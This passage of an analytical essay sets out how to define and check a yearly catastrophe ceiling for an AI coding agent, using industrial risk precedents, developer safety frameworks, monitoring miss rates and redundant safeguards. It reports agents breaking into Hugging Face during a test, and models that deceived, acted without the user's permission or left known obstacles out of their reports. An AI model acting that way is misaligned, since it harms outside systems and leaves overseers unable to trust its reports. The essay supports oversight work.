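HSE's criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as the chemical plants that one company runs at one location, whereas the coding agent has a million instances. If a country has 50 chemical sites and each is at HSE's limit, the chance that at least one of them kills 50 or more people in a given year is about 1 in 100, the same as the coding agent's ceiling. A developer could argue that its agent does as much good as 50 chemical sites and so may carry as much risk.

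The argument has some merit, because a limit that doesn't depend on size would allow a tiny service and a huge one the same total risk. However, raising the ceiling as the service grows would give the people at risk less and less protection. The 50 sites also differ from the agent in that their hazards are separate. An explosion at one site seldom reaches the next, whereas the agent's instances all share one model.

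The number of people a chemical site can kill is also limited, because a toxic cloud travels only so far. The harm a coding agent can do has no comparable geographic boundary. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit for AI may have to apply worldwide, since companies offer their systems everywhere and a cyberattack can reach any connected computer.

It would be reasonable to treat HSE's figure as the default for catastrophes near the 50-death level and ask a developer that wants a looser ceiling to justify the difference. For a ceiling of 1 in 100, the developer would need to show that the people who share the risk receive benefits that make up for 50 times as much of it. The comparison with 50 sites does not help with disasters larger than any one site could cause, which need their own, much lower limits.

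### What cost-benefit analysis would justify

HSE also publishes a value for preventing a death, which it uses to weigh safety measures against their costs. In 2001 it was about £1 million, a figure that came from appraisals of new roads. HSE stresses that this is the value of reducing a risk spread over many people, not the worth of a particular person's life. It considers higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dislike.

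For a catastrophe with 50 deaths, tightening the coding agent's ceiling from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000 would prevent 0.49 expected deaths a year. At £1 million per death prevented, this is worth £490,000 a year, or 49p per instance. For a billion-dollar loss, the same reduction would be worth $9.8 million a year. These are small sums for a service of this size. If the extra safety cost much more than this, a simple cost-benefit comparison would favour the looser ceiling, although ALARP would require the developer to spend more than the break-even amount.

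That result is a good reason not to rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. HSE distinguishes a utility-based criterion, which weighs benefits against costs, from an equity-based one, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. A risk above an equity-based limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. The same agent can meet one criterion and fail the other, and more data would not resolve the conflict.

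Public reaction can outweigh both calculations. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay, England. The historic risk of death in such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved formal licensing for much larger hazards, such as explosives and nuclear installations. But public consultation supported licensing companies that run adventure activities, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care society expects from organisations responsible for young people.

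Benefits are even harder to measure than harms. Shipping regulators measured benefit by company revenue and borrowed a ratio from aviation for how much benefit outweighs one expected death. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may miss much of what AI contributes, such as scientific advances. The method would also give the highest risk ceiling to the developer that earns the most.

### From a risk ceiling to a capability threshold

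Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as the coding agent's ceiling. They compare it with a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause, but ability is only a proxy for risk. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has far more users or its users' systems are better defended.

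Their main argument for risk thresholds is that such thresholds directly concern harm to society. A single measure of harm also lets a developer compare, say, cyberattacks with biological weapons and put its safety effort where it prevents the most harm. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator that sets only a limit can leave companies free to find better or cheaper ways to meet it.

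The main argument against firm limits on total risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Such a limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one step of a scenario, such as acquiring or releasing a biological weapon, so that nobody can easily manipulate the final figure.

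Koessler and colleagues advise developers to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, in three steps. The developer first states how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model of how an ability could lead to harm and how likely each step is. Finally, it works out what level of ability would push the risk above the ceiling, and which safeguards would bring it back down. The coding agent's developer might conclude that the risk would exceed the ceiling once the agent could break into well-defended hospital networks without help, and make that ability a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates may also inform a launch decision directly, but should not be the only basis for it until they become more reliable.

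This advice suits deliberate misuse better than accidents. An attacker can do more with a more capable model, but a fairly weak agent can wipe a hospital's records by mistake if it has the necessary access. The yearly chance of such a mistake depends mostly on how reliable the agent is and how many episodes it runs, neither of which is a capability. If use doubles, expected accidents double, but the agent's capability test results stay the same. A direct ceiling on accidents is therefore worth having now, even if the first estimates are rough. Accidents also have precursors that the developer can count.

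*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader view of what a ceiling should cover. The paper, written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, defines intolerable risks to include severe harm to human rights, rising inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms, as well as deaths and economic loss. A count of deaths in single events would miss harms such as large-scale discrimination, which can build up over years. But these harms are difficult to put on an F/N curve, and the paper recommends supplementing numerical estimates with qualitative assessments.

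They also recommend a margin of safety, and prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. If the coding agent's developer thinks its risk estimate could be ten times too low, it should launch only if the estimate is at most 1 in 1,000. Even if the estimate were that far off, the true risk would not exceed the ceiling of 1 in 100. The margin helps only if the developer is honest about how wrong its estimate could be.

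### Analogies with aviation and nuclear power

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a meeting of AI developers, researchers, and people from aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's report on the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that the most advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents. The systems also have so many uses that it is hard to foresee how they could do harm. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

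The reply shows that an industry can start setting limits early, but it doesn't show that an older industry's limits fit a new one. An aircraft type also stays much the same for years after certification, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months, before collecting much evidence about it.

Experts have mixed views on borrowing risk limits from other industries. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with the OECD, scored the answers of 166 experts from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, the experts mildly agreed that risk thresholds should draw on other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more that the limits of other industries may not apply to AI (0.82). They gave about the same support to justifying a limit with expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral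 on using the risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02).

The experts agreed more on the form that limits should take. They supported one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with an ALARP rule in between (0.90). This is essentially the British scheme. They were neutral on whether exceeding a limit should automatically block a launch (0.00), mainly because they doubted the estimates. The sample came from the OECD's own network and a selected group of AI researchers, and Schuett and colleagues note that asking about thresholds at all may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

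### Absolute and marginal risk

A ceiling can limit the total risk from an agent (absolute risk) or only the risk it adds to what was there before (marginal risk). The difference matters when the agent takes over work that was already being done. Suppose that human programmers doing the coding agent's work would have a 3% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Replacing them with an agent that has a 1% chance would lower the risk. But if an earlier agent with a 0.5% chance had already taken over the work, the new agent would double the risk.

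Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, but not where AI creates the danger, as with systems that escape human control. They want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. They also warn that if the baseline includes competitors' systems, each company could justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

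*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies compare their models with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If a developer releases a new model every month and allows each one 10% more risk than the last, the risk more than triples in a year, although each increase looks small.

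European transport regulation has a stricter version of the marginal approach, known by its French initials as GAMAB ("overall at least as good"). It requires that a new system add no risk compared with the existing state of the art. This prevents the steady rise in risk, but it works only if the existing system is safe enough to serve as a standard, which is far from clear for AI agents.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by stating its ceiling as an absolute risk and publishing the marginal risk next to it, measured against a baseline with a fixed date. But even an absolute ceiling limits only one developer's risk, and no single developer can limit the total across all of them. If ten developers each run a service with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is close to 10%.

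### Who has the standing to decide

Whenever a company releases a model, it implicitly decides how much risk is acceptable. The company collects the income from the launch, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in that decision. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, but encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

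The experts in the OECD survey strongly rejected limits set by AI companies alone (−1.43), and mildly rejected limits set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). They supported input from the general public (0.66) less than input from academic institutions (1.43), and Schuett and colleagues report a concern that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute.

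Nuclear regulators met the same objection decades ago. In its document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, HSE recalls that many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp. HSE disagreed, and thought the public ought to have an accurate account of major industrial risks and how companies control them. The choice between 1 in 100 and 1 in 5,000 is mostly about values, and people can have an opinion on it without knowing how a language model works. Technical knowledge matters much more for checking whether an agent meets the ceiling.

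Participants at the OECD's meeting also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. If the coding agent's developer has to choose a ceiling before any regulator does, it should publish how it arrived at 1 in 100, including the precedents it rejected, the benefits it counted and the limits it set for events that would kill far more than 50 people.

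## What developers and regulators state today

No large AI developer appears to have published a ceiling like the coding agent's 1 in 100 a year. The numbers companies do publish describe how bad a harm would have to be, how capable a model is, or how fast someone can shut it down. For the risk that remains, they mostly use words such as "sufficient" or "low".

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

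OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on catastrophic risk, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are far higher than those in California's and New York's laws, so an accident that killed 500 people would exceed the legal threshold but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, along with the "systemic risks" of EU law. When OpenAI (2026) announced this newer document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

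OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability thresholds and attaches no probability to severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits to releasing a High model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. In practice, OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is small enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

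A model that reaches a risk threshold needs safeguards but can still be launched. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The finding alone doesn't show how likely severe harm is with those safeguards in place.

The thresholds also cover only some kinds of danger. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A coding agent that mistakenly changes drug doses in a hospital fits none of these categories. The April 2025 update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards into separate research categories, for which the company was still developing tests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses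 Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. The new version could add a limit on accidents.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings its own complexity.

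Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would then go ahead only if the most cautious reviewer accepts the risk, so the company's risk tolerance is effectively that person's and may change when someone else takes the job. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that the board and members of the technical staff should ideally have vetoes too, so that the power is not held at one level of management.

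The guidelines do call for some measurement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. They also ask developers to monitor agents live with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches a large share of misaligned actions. A developer could state recall with a number, a unit and a confidence level, for example by committing to catch at least 99% of dangerous commands, shown at 95% confidence.

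By the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Nobody can judge that without knowing what "acceptably" means. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation therefore chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk.

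The definition also limits the argument to a specific context, and OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. For the coding agent, they would apply to the model's training but not to the 3.65 billion episodes that follow each year. Training still needs its own limit, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and a limit on deployment alone would not have counted that attack.

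thezvi considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harm as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Such attempts are precursors, and a developer that leaves them out throws away some of its best evidence about how often its safeguards matter.

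### What OpenAI says about deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the approach beyond training. It divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI has tightened its controls since the Hugging Face attack, for example by training frontier models without live internet access, but it still relies on judgement to decide whether the protections are sufficient for a model to move on.

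Developers could easily replace some of their wording with figures. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings. If a developer monitored 90% of the coding agent's episodes, the other 365 million a year would run unmonitored. How much that matters depends on whether those episodes are all low-risk or include work for the customers with the most sensitive systems.

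OpenAI gives one precise figure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company can stop its research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI can test this as often as it likes, unlike a yearly probability of catastrophe. If the same limit applied to the coding agent, at a billion actions a day, its instances would still take about 400,000 actions before they all stopped. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, so the harm depends just as much on how long it takes to notice the problem.

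### Verbal grades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used similar wording. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview, quotes a requirement to explain how the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". Anthropic's 2024 sketches of possible safety cases did not name a target rate. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, makes risk reports a regular part of the process.

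Readers can interpret a grade like Anthropic's in very different ways. If "very low" means a 1 in 100 chance a year, the coding agent can fail at most once in 365 billion episodes. If it means 1 in a million, the agent can fail at most once in 3.65 quadrillion episodes, and the developer needs 10,000 times as much evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids this problem by defining each of its terms as a range of probabilities. For example, "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. An AI developer could do the same without claiming to know the exact risk.

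Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. According to the 2025 overview, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Alongside the September 2025 version, the company described safety case reviews that show how it has reduced risks to "manageable levels" before an external launch. The company makes it fairly clear who decides, but not how much risk it considers manageable.

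### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a ceiling. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

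Under the chapter on safety and security, a developer must decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. The developer may add risk estimates to the tiers but need not. It must then explain why using the tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable, and apply a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

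The Code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, whether as a probability distribution, a score or a purely qualitative assessment. It sets no common ceiling, unit of exposure or confidence level. The coding agent's developer could therefore comply by naming "able to break into well-defended hospital networks without help" as a tier and describing the safeguards it would add at that point.

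Even so, it's hard for a developer to explain why a tier keeps risk acceptable without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. An official reviewing the framework could ask the developer how much. The Code also allows direct limits on accidents. For risks outside its four specified categories (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), a developer may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. For example, a developer that identified accidents in hospital software as a systemic risk could set a yearly limit on them.

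### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotes and reasons for each company on every criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm.

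Stelling and colleagues object to thresholds that rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, whether quantitative or qualitative, so these low scores are not just a penalty for refusing to give numbers. They also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found anywhere in the group would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Copying competitors would therefore solve much less of the problem in risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that are still in development.

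The study is a limited guide to safety. It measures whether a company has written a commitment down, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The benchmark comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. A company that rejects explicit tolerances on principle will score badly against this benchmark, however careful the company is. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

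Since the grading, OpenAI has added its governance framework, guidelines for training and reviews at each stage of deployment, and Anthropic has replaced its policy with version 3. OpenAI's newer documents would probably score higher on safeguards and oversight. The change on risk tolerance looks much smaller, because OpenAI still described its standard as "sufficient" protection in November 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily distinguish these from legitimate adaptation when companies publish no change log.

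### Should developers publish a number?

Developers leave out a number mainly because risk estimates are still unreliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's tests as proxies for a model's behaviour in real use. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand could give false assurance, especially if it looked precise, so a company that expects an error that large has good reason to hesitate before publishing its estimate.

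Critics reply that every release implies a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find this implicit tolerance hard to examine.

OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 support this reply. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The limit of what OpenAI accepts seems to lie somewhere between the two. But outsiders can't convert these test results into a probability of catastrophe, and OpenAI may not be able to either. Risk also may not have been the only reason for the cancellation, since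 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated it as a normal product decision.

The critics are right about the ceiling, but it doesn't follow that a developer should publish a precise estimate. A ceiling is a choice about how much risk to accept, so a developer can set one without data on how often agents fail. The coding agent's developer could announce a ceiling of 1 in 100 a year, estimate the actual rate at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, and admit that it can't yet show that the agent is safe enough. This would be more embarrassing than writing "low", but much more useful to anyone deciding whether to use the agent in a hospital.

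For now, a ceiling that nobody can check is partly an empty promise, as a developer might object. But Stelling and colleagues point out that publishing one lets others see when a company lowers its standards. A company that raised its ceiling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would have to explain the change, whereas a company that promised only "sufficient" protection could loosen its standard by the same amount without changing the wording.

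California's SB 53 may discourage companies from making precise commitments. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies can break a commitment to a firm number, which the state can check, much more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate". A rule requiring every company to state a ceiling in the same unit would remove the advantage of being vague.

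A limit can be checkable without being a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. The coding agent's developer could commit to never letting an instance change drug-dosing software without a person's approval, and an inspector could verify this. Such rules suit hazards the developer has foreseen. They don't limit the total risk from hazards nobody has thought of, so they can supplement a ceiling but not replace it.

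Commentators also disagree about whether developers may accept any risk to outsiders. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, says OpenAI's position is that its training must happen and that it will try to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should first guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi accepts some expected interference if OpenAI can easily afford to pay for the damage and does so, but not if the damage could be unbounded. This rule works for lost data or a day's downtime, but it doesn't justify a maximum acceptable rate for catastrophes, because a developer cannot compensate people who have died.

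### A shared limit on ability

Competition gives companies another reason not to publish a ceiling on the chance of disaster they accept. The first to do so would attract bad headlines, while its rivals could keep quiet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants shared safety standards, partly so that companies that take more precautions are not at a disadvantage. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit.

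OpenAI proposes to base these limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is a number, unlike "sufficient", but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so others can't verify them.

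Even a perfect measure of ability would not provide a target rate, since risk also depends on safeguards and exposure. Shared standards could set a maximum yearly rate of catastrophic actions as well as a limit on ability. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety-focused standards organisation by early 2027, which could write these standards. If it adopted a maximum rate, no company would have to be the first to publish one.

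## Dividing the ceiling among hazards, safeguards and instances

A ceiling of 1 in 100 a year covers every way the coding agent could cause a catastrophe, and no single test can check them all. The developer therefore has to divide the ceiling into smaller limits that it can test and that add up to no more than 1 in 100 a year.

### Shares for different kinds of catastrophe

Suppose the developer lists four hazards: mistakes in safety-critical software, mass destruction of data, cyberattacks that nobody requested, and help for a user who intends harm. If it divides the ceiling equally among these and a fifth category for hazards it has not thought of, each gets a limit of 1 in 500 a year, or about 1 in 1.8 trillion episodes. Meeting all five limits keeps the total risk within the ceiling however the hazards are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't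 exceed the sum of their separate chances.

Equal shares are simple, and they leave the developer little room to give the loosest limit to the hazard it finds hardest to control. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from dividing a total equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions. But the shares depend on how the developer lists the hazards. If it counts cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and power grids as three hazards, cyberattacks get three shares.

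The cheapest division usually gives larger shares to hazards that are more expensive to test. Halving a hazard's share doubles the number of test episodes needed to support it, so if each episode for hazard i costs cᵢ, the total cost is lowest when the shares are proportional to √cᵢ. Suppose there are two hazards, and an episode in a realistic simulated hospital costs 100 times as much as one with an ordinary database. The cheapest division gives the hospital hazard ten times the database hazard's share, and testing then costs 40% less than with equal shares. But this division would allow ten times as many disasters in hospitals as in databases, only because hospitals are more expensive to simulate.

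Severity is a better reason for unequal shares. Limits on societal risk get stricter as the number of deaths rises, so a hazard that could kill 5,000 people should get a much smaller share than one that could kill 50. A developer could start from equal shares, shrink those of the deadliest hazards, and publish a reason for any share it enlarges.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) object to adding up different kinds of harm. They work for the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they call their analysis preliminary. They argue that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record into dollars, so they set a separate limit for each kind of harm, plus a limit on irreversible disasters that nobody may trade against the others. Their objection has less force for the coding agent, because its developer adds up the probabilities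 of events above one severity level, not the harms themselves. But that level still treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to more than $1 billion in damage, which is a value judgement of the kind they describe.

The share for unknown hazards is the hardest to set because nobody can design a test for them. The developer can at least check that share against the precursors it records. If half of those precursors fit none of the four hazards on its list, a share of one fifth is probably too small.

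### From the ceiling to a tolerable number of attempts

Even a single hazard's limit is far too strict to test directly, so the developer also divides the path to a catastrophe into steps:

expected catastrophes per year = episodes per year × attempts per episode × chance that the safeguards miss an attempt × chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe.

An attempt here means an action or sequence of actions that could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. An attempt can be unintentional, so a careless deletion counts as much as a deliberate attack. The figures below use the whole ceiling of 1 in 100, so a hazard allotted a fifth of it would need limits five times stricter.

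| Factor | Value for the coding agent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 3.65 billion episodes a year | Usage records and a cap on use |
| Attempt rate | 1 in 36.5 million episodes | Ordinary test episodes and records of real use |
| Miss rate | 1 in 1,000 attempts | Attempts that testers stage on purpose |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 10 missed attempts | Expert judgement and past accidents |

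If every dangerous attempt caused a catastrophe, the agent could make one in only 2.7 × 10⁻¹² of its episodes. If safeguards miss 1 in 1,000 attempts and 1 in 10 missed attempts causes a catastrophe, the tolerable attempt rate rises 10,000-fold to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about 100 attempts a year. The safeguards would then miss about one attempt every ten years, and the expected number of catastrophes would be one per century.

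A developer can easily count a safeguard twice in this calculation. If it measures the attempt rate with a safeguard switched on, it can't also count that safeguard in the miss rate.

Each factor must also hold for the cases that remain after the previous factors are applied. Suppose a tenth of all attempts happen during emergencies, and the safeguards miss 1 in 100 of those and none of the others. Suppose also that an unstopped attempt has a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe in an emergency and a 5% chance otherwise. The average miss rate is then 1 in 1,000, and the average chance of catastrophe is 10%. Both averages match the table, but every missed attempt happens in an emergency and so has a 55% chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's rate of catastrophes would be 5.5 times its ceiling.

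Nagaraj and Lee show a similar effect in a simulation of customer-service agents with invented parameters. They adapt banks' formula for expected credit losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. In about 3% of their 500,000 episodes, an attack raises all three at once. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the true average in the simulation is $1,775. Of the worst 1% of episodes, 98% involve an attack.

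### Evidence for each factor

The developer can measure the miss rate by staging dangerous attempts instead of waiting for them to occur. If the safeguard stops every one of about 3,000 independent attempts, that supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Small variations on a few attempts would be much weaker evidence, because they are not independent.

Nagaraj and Lee doubt that a limit on probability is any use against irreversible harm. In their simulation, human review could not reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe below about 1 in 1,500 per session, which means 660 a year at a million sessions. They conclude that developers must make such actions impossible, for example by removing the necessary access. The simulation shows that 1 in 1,000 per session is far too loose a limit, but it doesn't rule out the coding agent's limit, which already accounts for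 the number of episodes. Removing access is often the best option, but somebody can misconfigure access rights, so the developer still needs evidence that the action is impossible.

The confidence levels also have to be combined. If the developer has separate 95% upper bounds for the attempt rate, the miss rate and the chance of harm, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can therefore be as high as 15%, so the product of the three bounds is guaranteed to hold with only 85% confidence. For 95% overall, each bound needs about 98.3% confidence, and the developer has to stage about 4,100 attempts instead of 3,000. In practice, the product will often be too pessimistic, because the three factors are unlikely to all be as bad as their bounds allow, but the developer can't rely on this without further assumptions.

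### Asking experts about the last factor

The developer has to rely mostly on experts to estimate how often a missed attempt leads to a catastrophe, because nobody can cause real catastrophes to measure it. Past accidents help a little, for instance by showing how quickly hospital staff notice a wrong dose.

Experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Someone who knows hospital software can reason about what happens if an agent changes the dosing rules in ten hospitals at 3 a.m., but has little to go on when asked about the chance of a catastrophe this year. Narrow questions also show where experts disagree. However, the developer chooses which steps to ask about and how to combine them, and experts who agree on every step may still reject the resulting overall probability. Asking them to estimate that probability directly also makes sense, and a large gap between their estimate and the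 combined one suggests that the scenario leaves something out.

How the developer combines the experts' answers also matters. Suppose five experts put the chance of harm at 1 in 100, 1 in 30, 1 in 10, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2. The median is 1 in 10, but the average is about 1 in 6. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the developer should use the average, because the expected number of catastrophes is proportional to the chance of harm. The tolerable attempt rate then drops to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

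An expert's "95% sure" also differs from a 95% bound from 3,000 tests, and experts are often overconfident. A developer that distrusts the experts' answers can assume that every missed attempt causes a catastrophe. This makes the tolerable attempt rate ten times lower, at 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, but the developer has one fewer judgement to defend.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the coding agent has two layers of safeguards, and each misses 1 attempt in 100. If they failed independently, both would miss 1 attempt in 10,000. But a single cause can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on the problem and date its first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study.

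The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures has a shared cause that disables every layer, while the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is

β × q + ((1 − β) × q)².

For q = 1 in 100 and β = 10%, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.00008, so the two layers together miss about 1 attempt in 1,000. They would miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were fully independent.

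| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

At a β of 10%, adding a third layer provides almost no extra protection, whereas making the two existing layers less alike could make them several times more effective. The model slightly understates the benefit of a third layer because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all three. Engineers use more detailed models for causes that affect only some of the layers.

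An error here directly changes the ceiling. A developer that assumed its safeguards fail independently would calculate a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and tolerate 1,000 attempts a year. If β were actually 10%, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.11 a year, about 11 times the limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same causes. Components in a group are usually similar in task, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two safeguards that depend on the same AI model would belong in one group. But AI developers lack the long failure records that nuclear engineers use to estimate β, so a β of 10% would be a guess.

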